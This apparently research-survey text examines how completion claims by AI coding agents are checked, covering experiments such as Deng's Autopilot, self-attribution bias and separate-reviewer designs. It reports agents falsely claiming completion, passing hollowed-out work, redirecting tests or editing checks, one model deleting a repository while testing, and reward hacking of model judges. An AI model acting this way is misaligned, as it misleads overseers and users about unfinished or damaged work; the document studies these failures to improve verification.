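The second model can judge only what is already in the conversation, because it doesn't run commands or open files. The conversation includes the output of the agent's commands, but also whatever the agent says about them. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as all the tests in a certain folder passing.

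This advice is practical, but it makes a weak condition very easy to write. If the only test in the folder is the one the agent wrote for the path function, the condition "all tests pass" is met as soon as the function raises an error, and the second model would be right to confirm it. The user has set the weak target here, and the second model checks the work against that target instead of the original request. A condition can be up to 4,000 characters long, so the user could include the whole path request and an instruction to show the output of a test for each kind of bad path.

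Codex lets the working model decide whether the goal is complete. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal serves as both the first prompt and the completion criteria, so pasting in the full request makes those criteria match the specification. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* adds that the harness stores the goal with the conversation and requires the model to audit it against files, test results and other concrete evidence before marking it complete. The built-in audit instructions also tell the model to match every explicit requirement with evidence and to make sure that a test suite covers the requirements before relying on it, which addresses nearly the same failure as the one in the path function.

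Still, these are instructions to the model. Willison found that the feature works mainly through prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn, so a model that audits badly can presumably still mark its goal complete. OpenAI does distinguish running out of budget from completing the goal. When the budget runs out, the model has to stop, summarize its progress and say what should come next. OpenAI also recommends that goals specify when the agent should give up and report what is blocking it.

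Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company tries to avoid setting conditions that are too weak. Its engineers found that an agent can satisfy any stated outcome in ways they didn't intend. They now have Codex draft the goal, ask it how a lazy model could meet the draft with little work, and close those loopholes before the run starts. For the goal "raises an error on a bad path", this question would quickly reveal that a model could raise an error on every path.

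The engineers also noticed that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when they had told it to read everything. They built a tool that records which lines Codex has read, so they don't have to rely on its own claim. All this comes from practical experience on a joint project with OpenAI, without a controlled comparison, but the method takes little effort to try.

### Checking that nothing else changed

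A result can contain everything the user asked for and still be wrong because the agent damaged something else. Instructions about what to leave alone are also among the first to be lost from summaries, so a final check against the original specification may be the only way left to enforce them.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, make this part of the definition of done. Their example is a user who postpones a project briefing by one day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team have to change, while a flight that is already booked must stay as it is. The task is complete only if

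(S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve)

where S_observed is what the applications now show, S_desired is what should be true, S_preserve is what must not have changed, and ⊨ means "satisfies". A separate model session checks both halves on fresh screenshots. It also looks for signs that the agent really made the change, so that the agent can't take credit for something that was true beforehand.

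With GPT-5.6 Sol, TaskVM met every condition on 21 of 36 tasks. The same model met them all on 18 tasks when it acted directly and on 17 when it planned first. A lead of three tasks is weak evidence that TaskVM works better, and it took about 2.2 times as long as the model acting directly. Its verifier can check only what a screenshot shows, so it could miss a change to a hidden spreadsheet row. StateAct's gate reads the files for this reason.

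This is easier in software projects, because version control lists every changed file. For the path function, a checker could read that list and confirm that the agent added the function and its tests and changed nothing else.

### Interlock: training on work that passed the check

A gate works on one run at a time. In *Interlock*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of check to choose training examples, hoping the model itself will learn to finish the job.

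Interlock starts from the observation that requirements are often linked. For example, an agent may book the right flight but fail to update the traveler's schedule and budget. Interlock describes each task as a graph with three kinds of link. Grounding links connect a decision to the evidence and rules behind it, such as a travel policy. Coupling links join things that have to fit together, such as several bookings that share one budget. Realization links connect a decision to every place that has to reflect it, such as the schedule and the budget. A checklist with one line for the booking would miss most of these links.

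AI agents turn the graph into a folder of working files, a request and a private list of criteria. A reviewer then traces every link in the original graph through all three. This catches any requirement missing from both the request and the criteria, which comparing only those two would miss.

Two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each made five attempts at 3,278 such tasks. A judge that could open the files and run its own scripts accepted only attempts that met every mandatory requirement, and each model then trained on 8,957 of its own accepted attempts. On AutomationBench, an outside benchmark of work across several software services, the 27B model completed 18.3% of tasks after training, up from 14.3%. On Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks, it met 77.9% of the criteria, up from 74.0%. The 35B model improved by similar amounts.

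Some of the best evidence for inspecting the actual product comes from comparing two judges. Hao and colleagues had the same judge model filter the same attempts by the same criteria, once when it could open files and run scripts and once when it could only read a text description of the files. The 27B model trained on the text-only judge's selection scored 13.2% on AutomationBench, worse than with no training, and gained less on the other benchmarks than when trained on the other judge's selection. The judge that could open files wrote only about 11% more text per attempt.

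In one failed attempt, an agent had to schedule training for employees who were due for it. Its schedule matched its publication record, but both left out two of the six employees. A reader could find the omission only by checking the source records.

The main experiments didn't include a model trained on similar tasks without the links, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from them. Strict filtering of any long and varied tasks might have worked as well. The study didn't measure how often the models falsely claimed to be done. After training, the better of the two models still failed more than four in five AutomationBench tasks, so its claims of completion would need checking as much as before.

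## What a passed check proves

When a check rejects a result, the harness can identify the missing requirement. A pass is harder to interpret, because a check passes both when the work is right and when the check fails to detect an error. Deng set out to prove when a user can rely on a pass, and the proof is short enough to examine step by step.

### The No-False-Success theorem

In Deng's system, Autopilot, every step of the plan has a check that a program can run. Each fresh session does one piece of work, runs the step's check and records the literal result. The run moves on only if the check ran and passed. Otherwise the system retries, and if it reaches the retry limit, it stops and records why. A run can therefore end as "done" or "stalled".

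Let G be the statement that the original goal is met, and let g₁ to gₙ be the conditions that the plan's n checks are meant to test. The theorem has three premises:

1. Soundness: if a check passes, its condition really holds (check *i* passes ⇒ gᵢ).
2. Enforcement: a run can reach "done" only through checks that actually ran and passed.
3. Plan coverage: the conditions together guarantee the goal (g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⇒ G).

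If all three hold, no run ends as "done" with the goal unmet. To prove it, suppose a run has ended as "done". By enforcement, every check ran and passed. By soundness, every condition holds. By coverage, the goal is met. In symbols,

done ⇒ all n checks passed ⇒ g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⇒ G

The premises allow a check to reject good work. That error can only stall a finished job, so it never produces a false completion. The proof does not depend on the agent's confidence in its work.

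The theorem's premises already contain its conclusion. If the checks never pass wrongly, together guarantee the goal, and all have to pass, there is hardly anything left to prove. The theorem is more useful for diagnosing failures, because whenever a run falsely claims completion, at least one premise has failed, and each calls for a different repair. Coverage failed with the path function, and enforcement failed when a simpler harness recorded a success for a run that had left no code file. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves a similar theorem and adds that the proof doesn't show that any real implementation meets the premises, or that the agent ever finishes.

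Whether a defect is a failure of soundness or of coverage depends partly on how the plan is worded. If the plan's condition is "the function raises an error on one bad path", the check for the path function is sound, but the plan doesn't cover the request. If the condition is "the function rejects unsafe paths", the plan looks complete, but the check is unsound. The code is the same in both cases, but an auditor who reads only the plan will catch the defect under the first wording and probably miss it under the second.

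A passed check also applies only to the version of the work it ran on. If the agent passes a check that its function rejects symlinks in step two, then loses the symlink code while rewriting the function in step four, every check has passed but the finished function accepts symlinks. The harness can catch this by running all the checks again on the final version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tying each verdict to the exact version of the work and of the check that produced it.

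### Sound-looking checks that pass bad work

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often checks accept work they should reject. They maintain a catalogue of 69 small jobs for agents, such as balancing a ledger or completing a privacy policy. Each job has its own check, usually a short program. To test a check, they take finished work that it accepts, damage the work, and run the check again.

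In the first rounds, a program that had no access to the checks emptied files or filled them with spaces or filler text. Agents that had seen the job descriptions but not the checks also made 38 subtler edits. These rounds exposed 47 defects in checks that had already passed review. After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged results. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't trust this outcome, because they had used the same kinds of damage to find and fix the defects.

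They therefore froze the checks and tried a new kind of damage, which keeps the outline of the work but removes its content. A document keeps its headings but loses the text under them, a data file keeps its field names but loses the values, and a program keeps its functions but they do nothing. The frozen checks accepted 14 of 60 such results (23%, 95% interval 14–35%) and rejected none of 35 harmless edits.

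The raw count was 21 of 67. The researchers compared all 21 with the written requirements and dropped seven because the "damaged" work still met them. For example, one job was to remove fixed pauses from a set of tests, and emptying the tests does remove the pauses. These corrections are fair, but the researchers who made them also wrote the checks.

Ten of the 14 were requirements of the form "every dataset has an approved license", which is true if there are no datasets left. The ledger check in the earlier rounds had the same flaw. It required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could have passed on its first attempt by deleting every transaction. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but nothing checked for it. The fix is to check that the items exist before checking their properties.

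Another three were legal documents with the right headings and no text under them. The team had already fixed this fault in the check for operating manuals, but hadn't looked for it in the other checks.

A program made the damage behind the 23%, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents get bad work past a check. Agents may seldom hand in headings with no text. The figure does show that a clean record against known faults is little evidence that a check will catch unfamiliar ones. Checks written by professional programmers have similar gaps. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a patch that broke explicitly requested sort orders and still passed the benchmark's tests, which covered only the default order.

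When a language model does the checking, its errors may lean toward accepting the false claims it should catch. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that models acting as judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, and false claims of completion usually contain a lot of that language.

Retrying makes an unsound check worse. If a check accepts bad work with probability α, and an agent makes k bad attempts that it judges independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

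1 − (1 − α)^k

With α at 5% and ten attempts, that is 40%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a check that never tests a symlink will miss that fault every time. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same tendency in coding tasks. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and further attempts at the hard ones that remain are more likely to produce wrong code that passes the tests. When the study assigned a penalty to such code, extra attempts soon did more harm than good. Some checks also pass or fail at random, because of a slow network, for instance. If a harness reruns such a check until it passes, the pass may be due to luck, so the record should show how many tries it took.

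### Keeping the checks and the record out of reach

Enforcement holds only if the agent can't change the checks, skip them or rewrite their results. Deng tests the code that advances a run to make sure it never sets "done" without a passed check. However, the plan and its checks are in a version-controlled file, and the paper doesn't describe anything to stop an agent with disk access from editing that file.

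Bhardwaj and colleagues treat this as a problem of file ownership. Before a run, the job's author lists the files that the agent must never write to, including the check and its reference data. The harness scans the folder after every turn and stops the run if a protected file has changed. It also monitors the settings that determine which tests run, because an agent can get a pass by redirecting them without editing any test.

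Their own theorem covers only the premise that if a run ends as "done", the record contains a pass for every step and nothing the agent said about its work influenced that outcome. They add that a pass may be undeserved.

Each entry in the record includes a digest of the one before it, so a changed entry no longer matches the digest stored in the next. This doesn't protect the last entry, which holds the final verdict, because no entry follows it. An agent that can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every digest. Detecting either kind of change therefore requires someone to keep a digest of the last entry where the agent can't reach it.

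Even then, the harness must determine what it records independently of the check. An earlier version of this harness recorded which check had run based on the check's own output, so a forged answer would have gone into a record that nobody could alter.

### Two audits of coverage

Developers can test soundness and enforcement in advance because both concern programs, but they can't do the same for coverage, which concerns a plan that a model writes afresh for every request. If the agent derives its checks from its own reading of the request, any misreading carries over into the checks, and the work passes despite it. The completion target can therefore still differ from the request, but somebody can now compare the checks with the request before any work starts.

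Deng built two audits to make that comparison. One is a 61-line script that uses no model and runs in milliseconds. It checks that the plan includes every Python file name in the request and mentions tests if the request does. If the request contains a word such as "reject" or "safe", the script also checks that the plan contains "raises", "reject", "ValueError" or something similar.

The script caught all three of the weak planner's false completions listed in the appendices, each time because the plan had the wrong file name. Deng's main text describes the script as requiring a matching check for every kind of rejection, but in the published code a single matching word is enough, even if it appears only in the description of a step, which no program ever runs. The plan for the path function did check that the function raises a ValueError, so it would probably have passed with the right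 file name.

The other audit is the comparison by a second model that revealed the wrong number range and the missing thread-safety check in the weak model's plans. The second model checks whether the plan refers to every concrete requirement. It can't run code or open files, and the harness counts a garbled answer as a failure. This audit rejected all seven of the weak model's plans, including the one for the counter, which the script had passed. It also identified the dropped requirements themselves, whereas the script had detected only the file names. By default, Autopilot runs the script first and uses the model only if the script finds no problems.

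Both audits also block runs that would have gone well. With four stronger models on the same seven small tasks, they stopped 7 of 28 runs, and according to Deng the agent would have produced correct code in those seven. Three of the seven were for the path function. The judge was right that the plans didn't name every kind of bad path. The stronger models had compressed the request too, but their knowledge of path safety would have made up for the omissions when they wrote the code.

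A plan can also mention every requirement and still misunderstand one. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents build software in stages. When the agents' own tests covered all the acceptance criteria, the work passed the hidden tests for the new behavior in 54.9% of stages, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. Nearly half of the stages with full coverage therefore still failed the hidden tests. Deng acknowledges that the audits share this limit, because they compare wording, and a plan whose words match the request may still mean something else.

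### Deng's main experiment

The main experiment used 70 tasks. Twenty were small programming jobs in which the natural solution has a hidden flaw, and 50 were real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark drawn from open-source projects. Deng compared Autopilot, with both audits on, with two other designs. In Reflexion, the agent criticizes its own attempts and tries again. StateFlow leads the agent through a series of states but doesn't require a passed check before "done". Each design ran every task five times with each of three models, which makes

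70 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 3,150

runs of up to ten minutes. Hidden tests decided whether the work was correct.

| Outcome (of 1,050 runs each) | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and claimed as done | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Correct but not claimed | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| False completion | 10 (0.95%) | 85 (8.10%) | 263 (25.05%) |
| Not correct, no claim | 928 | 674 | 488 |

(The paper gives 85 for Autopilot's correct claims, but that makes the column add up to 1,055. Its success rate of 26.67% on the 300 runs of small tasks gives 80.)

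Autopilot made far fewer false claims, mainly because it seldom started work on the task. In 866 of its 1,050 runs, the audits rejected the plan before the agent had done anything. A harness that rejected every plan would have no false completions. Of the 184 runs in which work began, ten (5.4%) ended in a false completion. The appendix also mentions three runs that ended as "done" but failed the hidden tests, which Deng calls edge cases and counts as stalls. Counting them as false completions would raise the overall rate to 1.2%.

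Autopilot solved none of the real bugs in 750 runs. It falsely reported success five times, while StateFlow did so 253 times on the same tasks. On the small tasks, the three designs had false completion rates of 1.67%, 2.67% and 3.33%, and the difference between Autopilot and StateFlow could easily be due to chance.

A fairer measure is how often a claim of "done" was correct. Autopilot was correct in 80 of 90 claims, or 89%, compared with 52% for Reflexion and 53% for StateFlow. But Autopilot made most of its claims on the small tasks, where the other designs rarely went wrong either, so its higher rate isn't clear evidence that the checks helped. Deng doesn't split StateFlow's 293 successes by type of task. Either StateFlow solved more than 130 of the runs on real bugs, where Autopilot solved none, or its claims on the small tasks were at least as reliable as Autopilot's.

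Deng's experiment shows that Autopilot's enforced checks and audits together reduce false completions, but not how much of the reduction is due to the checks. Deng treats StateFlow as Autopilot without the enforced checks and uses the difference between them to measure the effect of enforcement. But StateFlow also lacks the audits, which blocked 82% of Autopilot's runs.

All ten of Autopilot's acknowledged false completions came from the strongest of the three models. Deng says the weaker ones couldn't write code plausible enough to pass the checks. Since the audits stopped most runs before any code was written, a simpler possibility is that the strongest model's plans passed more often, which gave it more chances to be wrong. The paper also describes the judge inconsistently, in one place as this same model and in another as a smaller model chosen so that no planner would approve its own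 work. If the first description is right, the model was auditing its own plans in all ten cases. Deng attributes the ten false completions to gaps in coverage but doesn't diagnose them individually, and some may have come from unsound checks.

The hidden tests are also only a stand-in for the goal. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics* describes a SWE-bench task whose tests import a helper function not mentioned in the request, so a correct solution without that helper fails. Some of the "false" claims on real bugs may therefore have been true.

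Deng also reports a null result on easy tasks. Two strong models completed all seven small tasks from the early trials, both with Autopilot and with a plain loop, and neither design made a false claim. In a pilot with the four easiest tasks, which the plain loop got right every time, Autopilot also wrote four correct programs but claimed only two were finished, because time ran out before the last check on the others. When the model would have got the job right anyway, the gate adds time without preventing any errors.

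### The price in unfinished work

Deng accepts that trade because a person can pick up a stalled job, whereas a wrong patch presented with confidence may be in use before anyone looks at it. That is a good argument when a coding agent runs overnight, but it is weaker if nearly every job stalls, because the user then has to do the agent's work.

Stricter checks accept fewer failed results but also reject more good ones wherever researchers measure both kinds of error. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared having a model write a program to check web tasks with having a model judge the results of the same tasks directly. The programs accepted 3.5% of failed results, compared with 31.7% for direct judgment, but they also accepted only 77.8% of good results, compared with 98.6%.

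Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring results to pass a new check as well as an existing one can't increase wrong acceptances or reduce wrong rejections, however bad the new check is. The proof is that any result that passes both checks must have passed the existing one.

Faults in the checking software can also cause wrong rejections. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports that a bug in its harness made 282 tests fail on every program, including the reference solution. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in its verifier, of which 24 caused it to reject correct work and only two caused it to accept incorrect work. Running a known-good solution through the checks first would expose many such faults.

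A gate can also check for the wrong thing. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents had to include a progress marker in their messages. The gate ended 22.7% of runs with the work unfinished because a marker was missing, and only 1.6% because an agent claimed completion too early.

Simple checks can prevent some false claims of success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that act in simulated physical environments. Some reached the goal and never reported it, and others reported success they hadn't achieved. Depending on the model, the agent had made no progress in 65–88% of the false reports, and even a crude check that something had changed would catch those. *CURA* (2026) added a step that tests whether a computer task is possible before the agent starts. It rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. The agent attempted the other seven impossible tasks and falsely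 claimed to have completed all of them.

If an agent claims success less often, its claims aren't necessarily more reliable. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents declared completion in nearly every run. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only about 65% of runs, but about 58% of those runs had failed (55% for one model), a failure rate within the range of the other four.

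### How much a pass is worth

A pass licenses a modest conclusion: the listed requirements were met, as far as the checks can tell, in the version that the checks examined. How confident a user should be also depends on how good the work usually is before anyone checks it. If a share p of results is good, and the check accepts good results with probability a and bad ones with probability α, the chance that a result which passes is good is

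P(good | pass) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·α)

The table applies this to the two kinds of check in *AgentProofBench*.

| Share of results that are good before the check | Good, given a pass from the checking program | Good, given a pass from the model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99% | 97% |
| 50% | 96% | 76% |
| 10% | 71% | 26% |

Passing the same check is much weaker evidence of success when the agent usually fails. If the agent never succeeds at a kind of task, every pass is wrong, however strict the check is. This happened with Autopilot on the real bugs, where its false completion rate was only 0.67% but all five of its completion claims were false.

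These averages also hide missing checks. If no check covers a requirement, α is effectively 1 for that requirement, because a result that fails only that requirement always passes. Suppose the path function has passed one check for each of its six requirements. An accurate final message would list the six inputs and what the function did with each, but it wouldn't call the function safe, because six inputs can't show that.

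## Who should do the checking

The path function passed because the agent checked it against its own plan. Getting someone else to check the work is the usual remedy, but it helps only if the second checker differs from the first in the right way. A verifier can be independent of the agent along three lines:

- *Model*: the verifier is a different language model, ideally from a different developer.
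- *Context*: the verifier works in a fresh session and hasn't seen the conversation in which the agent did the work.
- *Standard*: the verifier judges the work against the user's request, not against the agent's plan, tests or claims.

Only checking the work against a different standard directly addresses a weakened goal. If a stronger model or a fresh session of the same model checks the path function against the plan, it passes the work after confirming that the function rejects one bad path. But if the original agent rereads the request, which lists five rejections, it can notice that its check covers only one.

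A verifier with the right text can still compare badly, as the checklists in Kruthof's study showed. Using a different model or a fresh session makes the verifier less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

A verifier can also lose its independence by reading the builder's code, reasons or tests first. *Who Verifies the Builder?* notes that a second agent can pick up the builder's misreading of a request from any of these. Software engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two pieces of work based on the same interpretation fail on the same inputs. Two sessions of the same model may share some errors even if they share no text, because they have the same training.

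### How lenient models are towards their own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code patches and other actions. The work appeared either in the model's own part of the conversation or in a new conversation, where the user presented it. Models tended to rate the same work as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own.

On coding tasks, the researchers measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests above a randomly chosen one that failed (AUROC). It was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated a patch from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The bias mostly inflated the ratings of patches that failed. In another test, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious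 instruction planted in the code.

Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. A harness can therefore avoid much of it by pasting the work into a new session, without paying for a second model.

But a new session doesn't make the reviewer competent. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, models that reviewed a finished program barely beat chance. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of its own work, including code and tutorials. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, not significantly better than the 27.1% for one in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly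 worse than the fresh-session review.

Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), added reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, again not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session. One review by each model found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

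The two models also shared blind spots. In that comparison, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about

150 × (94/150) × (86/150) = 54

errors. They both missed 65.

These results come from one author and have not been peer reviewed, and the errors found were counted using an automatic matching rule that nobody audited. The study also provides little evidence about weakened targets, because a reviewer could find most of the planted errors without reading the request, and the fresh Claude sessions didn't get it. Three of the other reviewers did have the request but found only 14–21% of the missing-functionality errors, which are the most similar to an omitted requirement.

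The broadest evidence for using a different model comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions, and measured

gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers that the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or close relatives. One possible reason for the small gain from self-checks is that some reasoning models already check themselves while solving (Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers), which leaves less for a second look to find. The tasks were puzzles, mathematics and factual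 questions, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to agents.

### Seventeen ways to add checking

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding harness. The tests used about 30 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench and about 30 bugs in open-source projects from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each of seven models attempted every task three times. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks.

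The table shows the range of average gains, in percentage points, for each kind of checking. A cost of 1.00 is the cost of the same work without added checks.

| Kind of checking | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12 |
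| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76 for gates that reject |
| Review by a separate model | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 |

The instructions and reminders told the agent to run what it had built instead of rereading it. Agents seldom did this unprompted. In the Terminal-Bench runs without added checks, only 6–14% of the turns in which the agent edited files were followed by a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run. With reminders after each edit, the agent usually ran something within two turns.

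But an agent can run something without checking it against the whole request. In one task, Kimi K2.7 Code had to fix lines that were too wide for the page by swapping words for synonyms from a supplied list. Reminders led it to check part of the request, and it confirmed that the document compiled without warnings about wide lines, but some of its swaps broke the rules.

At the completion gates, the harness sent the agent a message telling it to inspect its changes, run them or keep working. Some messages said that an automated check had found the task incomplete. This was a bluff, because the harness sent them whatever the state of the work. The bluff still helped on average, and the best gate used it before time ran short. But when the rejection came as a user message, agents typically took 12–19 more steps afterwards, which helps explain the higher cost.

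For the separate review, a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, started in a fresh session with the user's task and access to the finished work. It ran its own checks and reported any faults to the agent. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates on lines that also contained an IP address. It tested the pattern only on lines where the address came before the date, and those tests passed. The reviewer tried "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1" and found that the pattern missed the date. The agent then fixed the pattern. The user had never required the address to come first, so the agent had tested its work against a narrower goal than the one it was given.

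This is good evidence for separate review, but not for any one of the three lines of independence. The reviewer differed from the agent in both model and context, so Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two differences. Every reviewer also had the original task, so the experiment doesn't measure how much having it helped.

It also measured whether the agent's results were correct rather than whether its claims were honest. If the reviewer objected, the standard design accepted the agent's next attempt without another review. A harness meant to prevent false claims of completion would need to check that attempt too.

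### Starting from the task or from the agent's claims

In two of the four review designs, the reviewer listed the task's requirements, then tested the work against them. In the other two, it also tried to disprove the agent's claims and assumptions. Zhang and colleagues tried each approach with the agent's changes alone and with the changes plus a full record of the run.

| What the reviewer saw | Approach | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
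|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | From the task | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes | Guided by claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes and full record | From the task | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Changes and full record | Guided by claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Starting from the task worked better than being guided by the claims in three of the four comparisons. The exception was SWE-bench with the full record available, where being guided by the claims worked better. The full record helped both approaches on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench it helped only the reviewer guided by the claims.

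The differences between the two approaches are also small. One percentage point is about six runs in 600. The direction of one of the four differences depends on whether one compares tasks solved or gains over the baseline. With the changes alone on Terminal-Bench, the claim-guided design solved slightly more tasks (62.7% against 62.0%) but had a smaller gain, because its baseline was higher.

These results are compatible with using the request as the standard. The claim-guided reviewers also had the task and were told to treat every claim as a hypothesis. None of the 17 designs had a separate reviewer that accepted the agent's plan as the definition of done, which is the arrangement that would have passed the path function.

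The researchers also tested review on 18 visual tasks, such as games and interactive 3D scenes. Human raters, who didn't know which was which, compared each result with one made without added checks. Each design was scored by net preference, the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. One instruction design and one reminder design each scored −3.2 points, and a completion gate scored +2.7. The four review designs, all guided by claims, scored between +13.2 and +23.8.

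Much of that lead comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max. Reviews of its work scored between +71 and +92, and without it the averages for the four designs fall to between about 4 and 13 points. Giving reviewers the full record again did not consistently help. Reviewers who saw only the changes did better, and on the coding benchmarks the record made the review itself 29–43% more expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving the reviewer the task and the changes by default.

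Additional review raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench slightly, from 62.7% with one review to 65.8% with four reviewers working separately and 66.1% with up to four rounds in succession. A single review cost $0.47 per run, compared with $0.62 for the four reviewers and $0.77 for the successive rounds. The effect varied by model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%, so developers should test extra rounds on the model they use.

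### When checking breaks the work

In another Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to set up a server that publishes two branches of a code repository as web pages. Kimi K2.7 Code reported that everything worked. The harness then prompted it to double-check by using the server as a real user would. Kimi ran a test that added text to both branches and published them, but it didn't remove the text afterward. Its last message reported that it had "verified the real outputs and exit codes", but the final grader rejected the result.

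Qwen3.7-Max failed the same task in a different way. Its starting instructions required it to test its work, so it deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also deleted the small program that published the pages, and the model tried to rebuild everything but failed. Both models passed the task in a run without added checking.

These two hand-picked cases show why a verifier shouldn't work on the only copy, though they don't show how often checking does damage. The separate reviewers in this study had no permission to change the finished work and were instructed to put any test files in a temporary folder.

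*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which one agent may propose that a task is complete and a read-only verifier decides whether to accept the claim. Weak evidence or an unclear result counts as a refusal.

A separate checker can still be unreliable, though. The same system had a second checker that only gave advice, and just 2 of its 518 recommendations to block were right. Nguyen and Tran sensibly left it as an adviser. They report a case study, mostly on synthetic events, and don't claim any improvement in the work itself.

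### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described separating building from evaluating in the harness that built the retro game maker, because models confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The problem was worst for visual design, which has no pass-or-fail test.

Separating the evaluator from the builder wasn't enough to make it strict. In early runs it found real faults, then decided they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for verdicts he or she disagreed with and rewrote the instructions. This took several rounds, and some bugs still got through. Even so, according to the post, making a separate evaluator skeptical is far easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

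Agreeing on what "done" means before each stage prevents the builder from weakening the standard later, but the builder drafts the agreement. If the draft omits a requirement and the evaluator doesn't object, the evaluator will then test the work against an incomplete list. The agreement's independence therefore depends on the evaluator's own reading of the product specification.

The evaluator was more useful when the task was harder for the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the builds were near the limit of what the model could do alone, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the separate stages and ran the evaluator only at the end. For tasks the newer model could handle well alone, the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead".

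The evaluator was still useful on a harder job, building a music production program that runs in a web browser. The builder's application looked good, but users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, which the specification explicitly required. After another round of work, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

This is a developer's account of its own product, without controls. In the main comparison, the full harness made a better game maker than a single agent, but it cost over 20 times as much and also had a planner, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The lesson about difficulty is more convincing, partly because it led Anthropic to use its own design less.

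### The verifier as a new target

If a verifier tells the agent what is wrong, the agent can work to satisfy the verifier instead of the user. This is the Goodhart problem again, with the verifier's opinion as the measure.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) found that when older models revised essays in response to a model judge, the judge's scores rose above those of human readers, especially when the judge and the writer shared the same context. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically improved an agent's instructions. The judge favored certain keywords, so the program changed the instructions to make every explanation open with a block of those words, which raised the score without adding anything useful.

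Tuning the verifier, as Anthropic did, carries a similar risk. That judge's developers adjusted it on 15 code folders until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. An evaluator tuned on a few logs may likewise be fitted to its engineer's opinions about those logs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes the broader point that a verifier used in training gives useful guidance until the model learns to exploit its weaknesses, and the developers then have to improve it.

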